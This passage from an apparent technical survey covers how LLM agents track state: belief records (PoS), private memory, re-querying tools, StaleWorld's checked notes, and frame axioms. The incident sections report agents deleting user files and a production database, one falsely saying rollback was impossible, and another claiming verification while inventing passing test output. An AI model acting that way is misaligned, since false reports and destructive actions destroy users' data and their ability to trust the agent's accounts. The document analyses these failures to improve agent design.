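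Wong and colleagues also replaced the history with a running summary of at most 25 tokens, which the model rewrote after each step. In the Tower of Hanoi, where only the current position matters, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 0.81 to 0.98 and DeepSeek-R1-14B's from 0.46 to 0.70. In a separate run, DeepSeek scored 0.57 when the simulator gave it the exact position and 0.49 with its own summary, so its summaries evidently lost or distorted some information.

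Results were mixed in a game where the player collects a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy. DeepSeek went from 0.53 to a perfect score, but several models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries that named nearby characters but left out their distances. In another set of tasks, weaker models sometimes wrongly noted that they had picked up an object, then stopped early, treating the task as finished.

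### PoS

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, set out to catch mistakes like these. Their system, PoS (short for Progression of States), combines a structured record with a validator and a procedure for getting the agent unstuck. It starts from an idea in decision theory. An agent that cannot see the whole environment can keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state s of the world given the history h so far:

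`b(s) = P(s | h)`

An agent with the correct belief state needs nothing else from its history. Nobody can compute the probabilities in a belief state for a realistic task, so PoS has the language model write an approximation in text. The record lists entities, states and relations. For the file agent, A and the archive are entities, "unlocked" is a state of A, and "is in" is a relation between A and the archive. Each state and relation has a note of its source and the model's confidence in it. The states are described in ordinary language, so PoS gets some of the benefits of both structured records and free text.

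The record also contains the goal and two lists of gaps. An epistemic gap is something the agent still has to find out, such as whether C is locked. An achievement gap is something it still has to bring about, such as getting C into the archive. The agent resolves one gap before starting on another.

After each action, the model uses the new observation to draft an updated record. A component called the Belief Sentinel checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that conflict with what the agent has observed. The Sentinel flags possible problems, and the agent's model makes any revisions before committing the draft. Both run on the same language model, so they may miss the same errors. The Sentinel checks new or changed entries at every step and the whole record every 8 steps, or every 32 on one benchmark.

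A consistent record does not stop an agent from going in circles. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping, and detect it with a health score computed over the last eight updates:

`health = 1 − P × max(S, R)`

P is the share of gaps open at the start of that period that stayed open throughout. S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record has returned to an earlier state. PoS computes P separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the lower health score. If every gap has stayed open and six of the eight updates brought no progress, health is at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is the threshold for stepping in. PoS then prompts the agent not to repeat the pattern it is stuck in and, depending on the kind of gap, to look for new evidence or change something in the environment.

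In one case, an agent was investigating slow requests in an inventory service and could not tell whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing. It kept searching logs that did not settle the question. After PoS intervened, the agent took three more unproductive steps, then checked processor activity and diagnosed the problem correctly.

Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three recent models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks. LOCA-Bench has 525 office and data tasks, with environment descriptions of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. RCA-100 has 103 software failures, and the agent must name the faulty component and the type of fault. ClinDiag has 604 cases here, and the agent must question a simulated patient record and give a diagnosis. The last two columns show results for PoS without the Sentinel's validation and for PoS without trapping detection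 and the recovery that follows it.

| Benchmark | Model | Raw history | PoS | No validation | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| LOCA-Bench | Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 65.7% |
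| RCA-100 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 36.9% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 32.0% | 49.5% | 47.6% | 42.7% |
| ClinDiag | Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 42.4% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 46.9% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 48.5% |

PoS beat the raw history in all twelve rows. It also beat four other ways of managing context, including one that keeps an audited list of requirements and facts. But the ablations give little support to the idea that writing the state down is enough. On LOCA-Bench, PoS without validation did about as well as the raw history, and slightly worse with two of the three models. With GLM-5.3 on ALFWorld, PoS without recovery solved one task fewer than the raw history. Luo and colleagues removed these parts only one at a time, so they did not measure the value of the record alone, which may be small.

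Validation made almost no difference on ClinDiag, where the agent only asks questions and changes nothing. It mattered more on LOCA-Bench and, with Qwen, on ALFWorld, where the agent must keep revising what it knows. One would expect this pattern if validation mainly prevents persistence failures.

The gains on RCA-100 have less to do with persistence. The agent is reading evidence about a failure, and its actions don't change the facts. With Qwen, the share of cases where the agent identified the right type of fault rose from 26.2% with the raw history to 39.8% with PoS, while the share where it identified the right component barely changed (68.9% to 68.0%). PoS seems to help by keeping the evidence for rival explanations in one place and prompting the agent to choose between them.

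On RCA-100 with Qwen, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as the raw history, averaging 1.8 million per case compared with 356,000. Choosing actions took about a fifth fewer tokens than it did with the raw history, but updating the record took 697,000 and the Sentinel another 822,000. Leaving out validation would cut the total by 36% and lower accuracy by 7.8 points. SKILL.state uses far fewer tokens because the model writes a small patch in the same reply as its action, and ordinary code validates it. Luo and colleagues gave every method the same number of actions but not the same number of tokens, so their results don't show whether the raw-history agent would have done as well with five times as many tokens. They suggest that a compact learned representation might eventually replace the text.

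### Whether stronger models need records less

On ALFWorld, PoS raised success by 26 points with Qwen3.7-Plus and by less than 4 with GLM-5.3. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect, though it looks as if better models outgrow the remedy, as Mozer and colleagues would expect them to. With the raw history, Qwen failed 50 of the 134 tasks and GLM only 9. PoS cut those failures to 15 and 4, a reduction of 70% for Qwen and 56% for GLM. These counts are so small that the difference between the percentages means little.

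On RCA-100, which left more room for improvement, PoS added 14.6 points with Qwen and 17.5 with GLM, even though GLM started with the higher score. But RCA-100 mostly tests how well a model weighs evidence, so this result only weakly supports the claim that strong models still need help with persistence.

Task length seems to matter more than one would guess from the benchmarks' averages. After ten warehouse steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% with only the history and 100% with only the record, and after 200 steps the gap had doubled. On LOCA-Bench, PoS's scores held fairly steady as the environment descriptions grew from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the longest setting, it led the best alternative by 11 to 16 points, depending on the model. In the tests by Rezaee and colleagues, older models often lost track after some number of steps, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track, especially when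 they reasoned in writing. A current model hardly needs a record for a job with three files and five steps, and a better model can probably go further without one, but people also give better models longer tasks.

### Private working memory

Some state is out of reach for even a perfect reader of the history, because the history does not contain it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* proves a version of this for games in which the agent picks a secret and then answers questions about it. The proof concerns agents whose reply depends only on the visible conversation, so that

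`reply ~ π(conversation so far, new question)`

where π is the agent's rule for choosing replies, which may involve chance. The agent has to meet two requirements. Its answers must all fit one fixed secret, and until the rules of the game settle the matter, the conversation must leave at least two secrets possible.

Suppose the file agent has secretly picked A or B, and the conversation so far fits both. The user asks whether it picked A. The correct answer depends on the choice, but the conversation is the same either way, so π gives the same probabilities of yes and no and can't guarantee a correct answer in both cases. The agent could state its choice in the visible conversation, but then the choice would no longer be secret.

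The argument assumes that the agent's pick can vary. An agent that always picked A could answer consistently without any memory. A pick that can vary has to be written somewhere, because a transformer computes its activations from the text it receives. Apart from small numerical differences, the same text produces the same activations. Sampling the next token introduces randomness, which affects later turns only through the tokens that the application keeps.

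The paper's test detects when an agent has made no lasting choice. A program plays hangman against the agent for four turns and then copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asks the agent to reveal the secret word. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret word is a particular one of five words that fit the letters so far, including the revealed one. The agent passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second task, the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness, as a medical student might ask it to for practice.

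Four open models, from 20 to 235 billion parameters, passed between 2% and 12% of hangman games when the program deleted their reasoning after each turn. Four existing memory systems did no better, scoring from 0% to 14%, because they take notes on the visible conversation, which never contained the secret word. Keeping all the hidden reasoning raised the pass rate to between 82% and 98%, but required about ten times as much extra text as a short private record.

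That record was usually under 100 tokens and held the agent's goals, facts and inferences. When the program made the model rewrite it on every turn, the four models passed between 76% and 100% of hangman games. Rewriting the whole record generally worked at least as well as making small edits to it. A note that holds one word and a plan is easy to copy out in full, though small edits would be better for a large record, such as one covering a warehouse with 500 shelves.

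Private records worked less reliably when the model could decide whether to update them. In hangman, Qwen3 32B fell from 92% with forced updates to 12% with optional ones. In the patient task, it passed only 18% of the time even with forced updates, and the paper reports that it tended to reveal the illness in the conversation.

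## The case for asking the environment again

The file agent needs a private record of its secrets and plans, but the rest of its state is already in the file system. A copy in a memory file can at best match the file system. So the agent could check where A is each time it needs to know, instead of remembering.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on this principle in the 1980s. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He added that a machine must sense the world appropriately and often enough.

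### Robots that looked

Brooks argued against the design of robots such as Shakey, for which Nilsson and Fikes wrote STRIPS. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan within the model and then acted. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) objected that such a planner could ignore the actual world. These robots were extremely slow and worked in surroundings that hardly ever changed. In Shakey's experiments, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move, but might detect it later if the block mattered to its task. The Cart, a similar robot at Stanford, failed because moving shadows disrupted its estimates of its own position.

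Brooks's group built Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert had no central model, and its control modules did not send each other messages. One module found a can and lined the robot up with it. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Because Herbert stored no expectation about where the can should be, it could not act on an outdated one.

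Brooks thought the frame problem came from describing the world in symbols, where a program can assume only what is explicitly stated. If a robot checks the world again each time it needs a fact, it doesn't have to infer that the fact still holds, and nobody has to write frame axioms for that fact.

Sensing the world "often enough" is harder for a language model agent than it was for Brooks's robots. The laser system on the robot Herbert produced a depth image every second, and the control programs in most of Brooks's robots ran on a 0.04-second clock. A language model agent senses nothing between tool calls. Each reading takes a turn and adds text to the history, so the agent or its developer has to decide what to check and when.

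Looking is especially useful after an action. In Allen, the group's first robot, an upper layer of the program chose a heading, while a lower layer steered around obstacles and could turn the robot off course. The upper layer therefore measured how the robot had moved and sent corrections.

### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files because an agent did not take this precaution. He was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

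The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and began moving files to the folder one at a time. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data After Making Cascading Mistakes* explains that Windows treats a move to a folder that does not exist as an instruction to rename the file.

Suppose the new folder was meant to be called "project" and the files were notes, budget and report. The first move renames notes to "project". The second renames budget to "project" and overwrites the notes. The third renames report to "project" and overwrites the budget, so only the contents of report remain, under the wrong name. Only the last file survived in Gupta's case too.

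Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to recover the files from that folder, which had never existed, then told him, "I have lost your data."

Listing the directory right after the command to create the folder would have prevented all of this. WinBuzzer calls this a "read-after-write" check. A listing after the first move would still have been in time, because it would have shown a file where the folder should be, and the agent had not yet overwritten anything. A written record would not have helped if the agent had only noted that it had created the folder.

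The story depends on Gupta's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes the loss as reported by him, and Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that Gupta's post has since disappeared. But the sequence of events fits how Windows handles the move command.

A check afterwards is too late to prevent the damage if one command does all of it. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported a case of this in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a script to rename files in bulk, and the script overwrote them. According to the user, the agent had not checked the new names for duplicates and did not count the files afterwards. Counting would only have revealed the loss, so the agent needed to compare the new names before it ran the script.

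### Tools that refuse an outdated edit

An agent that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to check for one, so some developers put the check in the harness, the software around the model. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) treats verification as a separate part of the harness that developers can change or switch off while keeping the same model.

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rejects an edit to an existing file if the model has not read the file or if the file has changed since the model last read it. A tool can enforce such a rule by storing the file's modification time at each read and comparing it with the current one when the model requests an edit. If they differ, the tool returns an error, and the model has to read the file again.

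Suppose the agent reads a settings file at step 3, a colleague changes the file at step 10, and the agent tries to save its own version at step 20. That save would erase the colleague's work unless a rule blocks saves to files that have changed since the agent last read them. Under such a rule, the agent gets an error message about the change. It does not have to remember the file correctly or doubt its memory.

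Other edit tools make the model quote the passage it wants to replace, and fail if the file does not contain exactly that text. This check catches changes to the passage but not elsewhere in the file. If a colleague has renamed a function at the top, the agent can still edit a line further down and leave the old name in it.

These rules cover only edits made through the edit tool. An agent can still move or overwrite files with an ordinary shell command, which is how Gupta lost his. The rules also don't apply when the agent uses an old fact without editing anything, such as when it reads B's lock at step 2 and tells the user at step 30 that B is still locked.

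### StaleWorld

Facts in a database are harder to guard than files, because an answer may depend on a few entries scattered across several applications. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe a user who asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and supplies the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the user's contacts, finds the friend's account on the payment service Venmo, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. Later the number passes to someone else. The next time the user asks, the agent uses the saved account without repeating the lookup and pays a stranger.

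Ren and Zhang built a benchmark of such cases called StaleWorld. It has 787 tasks in simulated applications for payments, phone calls, music, email, notes and files. An agent attempts each task six times. It keeps its memory between attempts, but the program restores the applications from a saved copy before each one, so the agent's earlier payments do not carry over.

After the third attempt, Ren and Zhang edit the database directly to change the correct answer or the correct target of the action. The agent gets no notice of the change. In a paired version of the same task, they leave the database alone. The model, instructions and step limits are the same in both versions.

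They then compared ordinary notes with notes that carry their own checks. A checked note contains an answer or a target, together with the facts it depends on. Each fact takes the form of a read-only query f and the result v that the query gave when the program wrote the note. For the Venmo payment, one query asks which contact has the phone number. When the agent retrieves the note later, ordinary code runs the queries again:

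`the note is valid if f₁(now) = v₁ and f₂(now) = v₂ and … and fᵣ(now) = vᵣ`

If every result matches and the task is a question, the program submits the stored answer without calling the language model. If the task is an action, the model receives the stored target but must still carry out the action, because the note shows whom to pay but not whether the payment has happened. If any result differs, the model solves the task from scratch, and a successful solution becomes a new note.

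Ren and Zhang wrote the queries by hand for nearly all of the 700 tasks in their main comparison, which used the model Qwen3.8-27B. The last column of the table counts actions on an outdated target, such as a payment to the wrong person, in 849 attempts at action tasks after the change.

| Agent | Attempts 1–3 | Attempts 4–6, database unchanged | Attempts 4–6, database changed | Wrong-target actions |
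|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 78.4% | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Checked notes | 74.2% | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |
| No memory | 72.2% | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |

The unchanged version matters because an agent with notes improves with practice. With ordinary notes, accuracy in the changed version fell by 60 points between the first three attempts and the last three. In the unchanged version it rose from 78.6% to 83.4% over the same attempts. The estimated effect of the change is the difference between the two:

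`(18.4 − 78.4) − (83.4 − 78.6) = −64.8 points`

By the same calculation, the change cost the agent with checked notes 9.7 points and the agent with no memory 2.8.

The agent with ordinary notes did far worse than an agent that remembered nothing. It could have queried the applications again, since it had the same tools as the others. But in all 1,260 cases where it had answered a question correctly before the change, it repeated the old answer afterwards.

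The completion rate for action tasks is misleading. After the change, the agent completed 43.3% of actions with ordinary notes, 40.6% with checked notes and 37.1% with no memory. Ordinary notes scored highest because they helped the agent finish the unchanged parts of its tasks before it ran out of steps. But the agent with those notes also acted on the wrong person or item in about one attempt in six.

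Checked notes did not restore the accuracy the agent had in the unchanged version, mostly because the agent learns from a failed check only that it must start again. On the first attempt after the change, the agent with checked notes succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the agent with no memory. On the next two attempts, when it had some new notes, it succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the agent with no memory. Of its 617 failures after the change, 553 occurred because it ran out of steps. Only one was an outdated answer, which the model reached by solving the task again and mistakenly making the same choice.

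After the change, the code rejected all 537 outdated notes on the first attempt. Ren and Zhang had confirmed before the experiment that every one of their hand-written checks would reject its old note in the changed database, so the result provides little evidence about changes that the author of a check did not anticipate. The accuracy figures are more informative because they measure how well an agent recovers once it knows that a note is wrong.

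The checks also had to ignore irrelevant changes, such as a payment to somebody else. In 3,271 checks after changes of this kind, the code never rejected a valid note. A cruder rule would reject a note whenever anything in the environment changed. In a separate simulation, a rule like that rejected valid notes 41.3% of the time on one type of query.

Another alternative is to let notes expire after a while. Ren and Zhang tested this on 49 tasks with changes at irregular times. Agents whose notes expired after a fixed number of attempts succeeded between 66% and 70% of the time after a change, compared with 89% for agents using an extended version of the checked notes. A note's age is a poor guide to whether it is still true, because a fact may stay the same for years or change the next day.

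StaleWorld repeats the same request six times, which might make memory too easy. In a further test, Ren and Zhang put notes from 56 tasks into one shared memory and reworded the requests. With ordinary notes, accuracy fell from 91.7% in the unchanged version to 25.6% in the changed one, with 73 wrong-target actions. With checked notes, it fell from 88.1% to 79.8%, with no wrong-target actions.

The checks protected a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, less. After the change, it took 18 wrong-target actions with checked notes, 19 with no memory, and 35 with ordinary notes. The checks stop an agent from reusing an outdated target, but the model can still pick a wrong one when it solves a task from scratch.

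### Checking everything or only the top few

A check detects changes only in the facts it lists. Ren and Zhang distinguish exact checks, which cover everything the answer depends on, from checks that take less work but cover only part of it. For a question about the contents of a note, an exact check can compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it is practically certain to change if anyone edits even one character. For the dinner payment, an exact check can look up the phone number. If an exact check passes, the stored answer is still correct, whatever else has changed in the database.

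Exact checks take many queries when an answer depends on a comparison. Suppose the user asks for the most played song in a library of 22 songs, and reading each play count takes a separate query. Ren and Zhang's alternative uses fewer queries. It confirms that the library still contains the same songs, then reads the counts of only the three songs that were at the top when the agent wrote the note.

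Say those three songs had 90, 80 and 70 plays, and the song in twelfth place had 20. While the agent is idle, the user plays that song on repeat until its count reaches 95, which makes it the most played. The library still contains the same 22 songs, and the former top three still have 90, 80 and 70 plays, so the check passes and the agent names the wrong song.

Ren and Zhang tested changes like this on 18 tasks. The exact check caught all 18 with an average of 27.6 queries, while the partial check used 8.8 and caught none. Ren and Zhang describe such jumps as adversarial and recommend the full scan where unlimited jumps are possible. The example suggests that such jumps may be fairly ordinary, at least for play counts.

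Both checks compare facts, so an attacker could pass them by replacing only the answer in a note. Ren and Zhang therefore added a guard that tests whether the answer is consistent with the stored results before the code runs any queries. In a small test with planted answers and targets, the guard rejected all 16 false notes.

Someone still has to decide which facts an answer depends on. Ren and Zhang, who knew what each question was about, decided this for these tasks. For tasks without a hand-written check, they had the model write its own.

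### Facts that no tool can read

An agent can look only at what its tools show. Even Brooks's robots had to store some things. One of them, Squirt, hid in dark corners and listened. After a sharp noise and a few minutes of silence, it came out and moved toward where the noise had come from. By then no sensor could detect the direction of the noise, so Squirt had to store it.

In software too, the current state often does not show how it came about. A directory listing shows that A is in the archive, but usually not who moved it there or why. Other facts are current, but no tool reports them. If the file agent's tools list locations but not locks, the agent can find out whether B is locked only by trying to change it. StaleWorld does not test this problem, because its hand-written checks cover only facts that the applications let an agent read.

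Sometimes the best way to find out whether an action will work is to try it. In another incident in July 2025, which Slashdot recounts alongside Gupta's, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin found that it worked.

### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the file agent lists the drafts folder, finds it empty and decides to delete it. A colleague saves a file there while the model is writing the command. The check was correct when it ran, but the deletion destroys the new file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An attacker can exploit it by swapping a file just after a program has approved it.

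Herbert's readings had little time to go out of date, since its hand closed as soon as something broke the beam. A language model agent may spend minutes reasoning between a reading and the action based on it. It can read the fact again just before it acts, but this shortens the gap without eliminating it.

A better solution is to make the check part of the action. The standard command for removing an empty folder fails if the folder contains anything. If the file agent uses that command instead of one that also deletes the contents, it cannot destroy C, even if it has forgotten that C is still there. A Slashdot reader pointed out that a backslash after the folder name in Gupta's case would have made the move command fail instead of renaming the file. The rule against outdated edits works similarly, because when the agent tries to save, the tool compares the file with the version the agent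 last read.

Many actions cannot carry such a condition. If a payment service accepts only an account and an amount, the agent cannot require that a phone number still belong to the friend. In StaleWorld, the code checks a note at the start of an attempt, and the model may then make up to 15 calls before it finishes. This delay is safe because nobody else changes the database during an attempt. Ren and Zhang acknowledge that real services have other users who might.

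### Queries that change what they read

Checking the environment can also change it. In one type of StaleWorld task, the agent must report how many unread emails the user has. Ren and Zhang's check works by listing the unread conversations. If an email service required a program to open each message to inspect it, and opening a message marked it as read, the check would change the number it was supposed to confirm. Reading a message from a queue can likewise remove it, so that another program never receives it.

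Ren and Zhang's simulated applications don't reproduce side effects of this kind, which they list as a limitation. As a precaution, their program limited the checks that the model wrote to logins and calls whose names began with words such as "show", "search", "list" or "get", and it compared the database before and after a trial run. These names are only a convention, so the comparison is the stronger safeguard. But it requires a copy of the environment that the program can inspect in full, and a bank or an email provider is unlikely to supply one.

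### Verification that never happened

Asking the environment again helps only if the agent actually does it. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report on Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes a session in which the agent apparently did not. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, proposed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then said it had implemented and verified the feature, and its summary included the output of three passing tests.

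The user searched the whole machine and found neither of the new files, one of which was supposed to contain the tests. When the user pointed this out, the agent said it had made up the test output to match the code it believed it had written. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, and the report doesn't establish whether the agent ever ran the test command. But the tests cannot have passed, because the file that was supposed to contain them was missing. Lemkin also complained of false test results in the Replit case.

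The Gemini CLI agent never checked for the folder, so an instruction to list it after creating it might have been enough. That instruction protects less well against an agent that may invent the listing, so it is safer for the harness to run the check and pass the raw result to both the model and the user. In StaleWorld, ordinary code ran the queries and compared the results, so the model could not make them up.

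The Antigravity user had been doing this by hand. A few days earlier, the agent had reported that a service was active when it was stuck in a restart loop, and the user found out by running the status command themselves.

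## The case that written state brings back frame axioms

At step 30, the file agent reads the line "B drafts, locked", which it wrote in its memory file at step 2. To rely on that line now, the agent has to assume that nobody has unlocked B since. Frame axioms existed to supply this kind of assumption, which suggests an objection to external state in general, that it may only move the frame problem from the model into the notes.

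### Four premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. A state record is useful only after the moment of writing.
2. To use it then, the agent must assume that its entries still hold.
3. Somebody must state this assumption, or build it into the model or the software around it.
4. Stating which facts survive which actions is what frame axioms did.

An agent that relies on records would therefore need frame axioms, or something equivalent.

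The first premise is nearly right. A model that writes "BADC" halfway through a list of swaps uses the line at once, before anything can move the files. But an agent keeps a memory file for later steps, when its contents may be out of date.

Dating every entry to avoid the second premise still leaves the agent needing the same assumption. "B was locked at step 2" stays true forever, so it can't become stale. But an agent that wants to edit B at step 30 needs to know whether B is locked at that step, and it can infer this from the dated entry only by assuming that the lock hasn't changed since. The date does help the agent judge how risky that assumption is.

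Under the third premise, the assumption can be written in a prompt or applied by code when it merges an update. The model may also make the assumption implicitly by treating old notes as current, as the StaleWorld agent with ordinary notes did.

The fourth premise is the weak one because it conflates frame axioms, such as "Moving A does not unlock B", with the persistence assumption that facts stay as they are unless something is known to have changed them. Three files need 45 frame axioms but only one persistence assumption, so the force of the objection depends on which of the two written state brings back.

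### One formula per fluent

Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to replace the long list without leaving classical logic. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive his solution in a few steps, which also work for B's lock. Two actions affect it:

`if a = lock(B), then B is locked after a`

`if a = unlock(B), then B is unlocked after a`

The next step is a completeness assumption, that nothing else affects B's lock. If B was unlocked before an action and locked after it, the action was lock(B). If B was locked before and unlocked after, the action was unlock(B). Together, the two effects and the two completeness statements are equivalent to one formula, the successor state axiom for B's lock:

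`locked(B, result(a, s)) ↔ a = lock(B) or (locked(B, s) and a ≠ unlock(B))`

In words, B is locked after an action if the action locked it, or if B was already locked and the action did not unlock it. This settles the case that the nine effect statements could not settle. The agent locks B, so B is locked. It then moves A, which is not the action of unlocking B, so B is still locked.

Seven of the nine actions don't change B's lock, so this formula replaces seven frame axioms. A similar formula for B's location replaces eight. Six formulas for three files therefore replace nine effect statements and 45 frame axioms, and with a variable in place of B, two formulas cover any number of files. Giving every file an owner takes one more formula, under which no action changes the owner.

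Brachman and Levesque point out that the completeness statements are "disguised versions of frame axioms". The second one is equivalent to saying that if B was locked and the action was not unlock(B), then B is still locked. This keeps the information in the old list but takes up less room, because the variable a stands for any action and the actions don't have to be listed one at a time.

The formulas also stay short, since each grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent. If the archive locks every file on arrival, the formula for B's lock needs one more clause, `or a = move(B, archive)`. A designer who doesn't know about this effect, or forgets it, will write a formula that wrongly implies B is still unlocked in the archive. Forgetting a frame axiom under the old method only left the fact undetermined. Reiter's method also requires deterministic actions, so a tool call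 that sometimes fails does not fit it directly.

Language models can draft the effects. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, had a model write rules such as "moving a block changes its location" in a formal action language, then revise them after seeing a reasoning program's output. In tests on 30 puzzles in 2024, 26 of the revised programs ran without syntax errors, but only 15 gave correct answers. Current models would surely do better, but the gap between 26 and 15 points to a problem that may remain, because a wrong or missing effect may not cause an error message.

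### Updating only what changed

When code updates a record by patches, as in SKILL.state, the record follows the STRIPS copying rule. The code applies one persistence assumption to the whole record, so a warehouse with 500 shelves needs no more rules than a folder with three files.

Records do need a persistence assumption, as the objection says. But if it means that someone must write the 45 axioms again, it is wrong, because STRIPS had already avoided them.

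The rule still requires each patch to list everything that changed. STRIPS designers could test their lists of effects in advance, but a language model writes a new list at every step, so it may list the archive's file lock at step 5 and omit it at step 12. But a model that waits for the tool's reply can record what happened, whereas a STRIPS list could only predict it. If the reply shows a lock that no designer foresaw, the model can add it to the patch.

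Agents that rewrite their whole record at each step, like StateAct's, don't get this help from code. With 100 files, a model that moves one has to copy 199 unchanged facts correctly, which is rather like applying the frame axioms one by one. The objection is therefore more serious for an agent that rewrites a prose summary than for one that patches a table.

### What a reading assumes

An agent that keeps no record and reads each fact when it needs it still relies on the assumption, because the knowledge it gets from a reading has to last until the agent uses it.

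In *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, Scherl and Levesque (2003) extended Reiter's method to an agent's knowledge, treating it as another fluent with its own successor state axiom. Suppose the file agent doesn't know whether B is locked or whether C is, so four arrangements of the two locks are possible. It reads B's lock and gets "locked", which leaves two arrangements. Then it moves A. To update the agent's knowledge, one applies the formulas for the locks to both arrangements. B was locked in both, and moving A doesn't unlock B, so B stays locked in both. The agent therefore still knows that B is locked and still doesn't know whether C is.

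In this account, memory is a by-product, and the agent continues to know a fact until something relevant changes. But this result depends on the formula for B's lock. Without that formula, moving A might have unlocked B, making the reading out of date after one action.

The reading itself needs an assumption too. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a general condition for what an agent knows after an action that returns information. For this example, it comes to:

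`the agent knows that B is locked after the reading if the reading is "locked", and the agent already knew that a reading of "locked" means B will be locked afterwards`

The second part holds only if reading the lock does not change it. This is a safe assumption for most locks, though some queries change what they read.

Re-querying still needs a persistence assumption, but usually a much safer one. An agent that reads a file's lock two seconds before editing the file has to assume only that the lock stays unchanged for two seconds, rather than for thirty steps. A conditional action, such as a command that removes a folder only if it is empty, doesn't need even that assumption.

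### Frame axioms in a prompt

Frame axioms have literally returned in one recent system. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes WorldEvolver, in which a language model predicts what an agent will observe after an action, and the agent can then choose a different action. Part of the predicting model's prompt has the heading "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules". The prompt includes instructions to treat each rule as a constraint and not to predict a change that the rules exclude.

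The system generates these rules automatically. After each action, it breaks the prediction and the observation into short statements, such as "fridge 1 is open", and compares them. If they differ, a language model looks for facts that changed in the prediction but not in the environment, and turns them into general rules. Its instructions include the example "Examining an object does not move it." For the file agent, such a rule might be "Moving one file does not unlock another."

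Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1. The score rises by 1/n when a later observation supports the rule and falls by 1/n when one contradicts it, where n is the number of rules. A rule is removed from the prompt when its score reaches zero, so if there are 20 rules, a bad one can still be in the prompt after 19 contradictions.

The list can be much shorter than the one McCarthy and Hayes faced. The model already predicts that most things will stay the same, so the system needs a rule only where the model wrongly predicted a change. Zhang and colleagues do not print the rules WorldEvolver learned, so it is hard to judge how many rules the system needs or how general they are.

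The WorldEvolver paper did test what the rules contribute to prediction. Besides the rules, the system stores past actions with their results, and shows the model the five whose wording is closest to the action in question. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the next observation word for word in the text games ALFWorld, which is set in a household, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

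| Game | Model | Neither | Rules only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 26B | 3.6% | 7.5% | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 2.7% | 6.7% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| ScienceWorld | Gemma 4 26B | 0.4% | 2.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 7.6% | 13.3% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

The examples helped far more than the rules, probably partly because the scoring was strict and examples show the model how the game phrases its messages, which rules about what stays the same do not. When the model already had examples, adding the rules gained 17 points for Gemma 4 26B in ScienceWorld and between 0.1 and 5.7 points in the other five rows.

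When Zhang and colleagues cleared all rules and examples between episodes in tests with Gemma 4 26B, prediction accuracy in ScienceWorld fell from 52% to 21%, but task success fell by only about one point. An agent can often recover from a wrong prediction once it sees the real result. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the rules alone help an agent finish its tasks.

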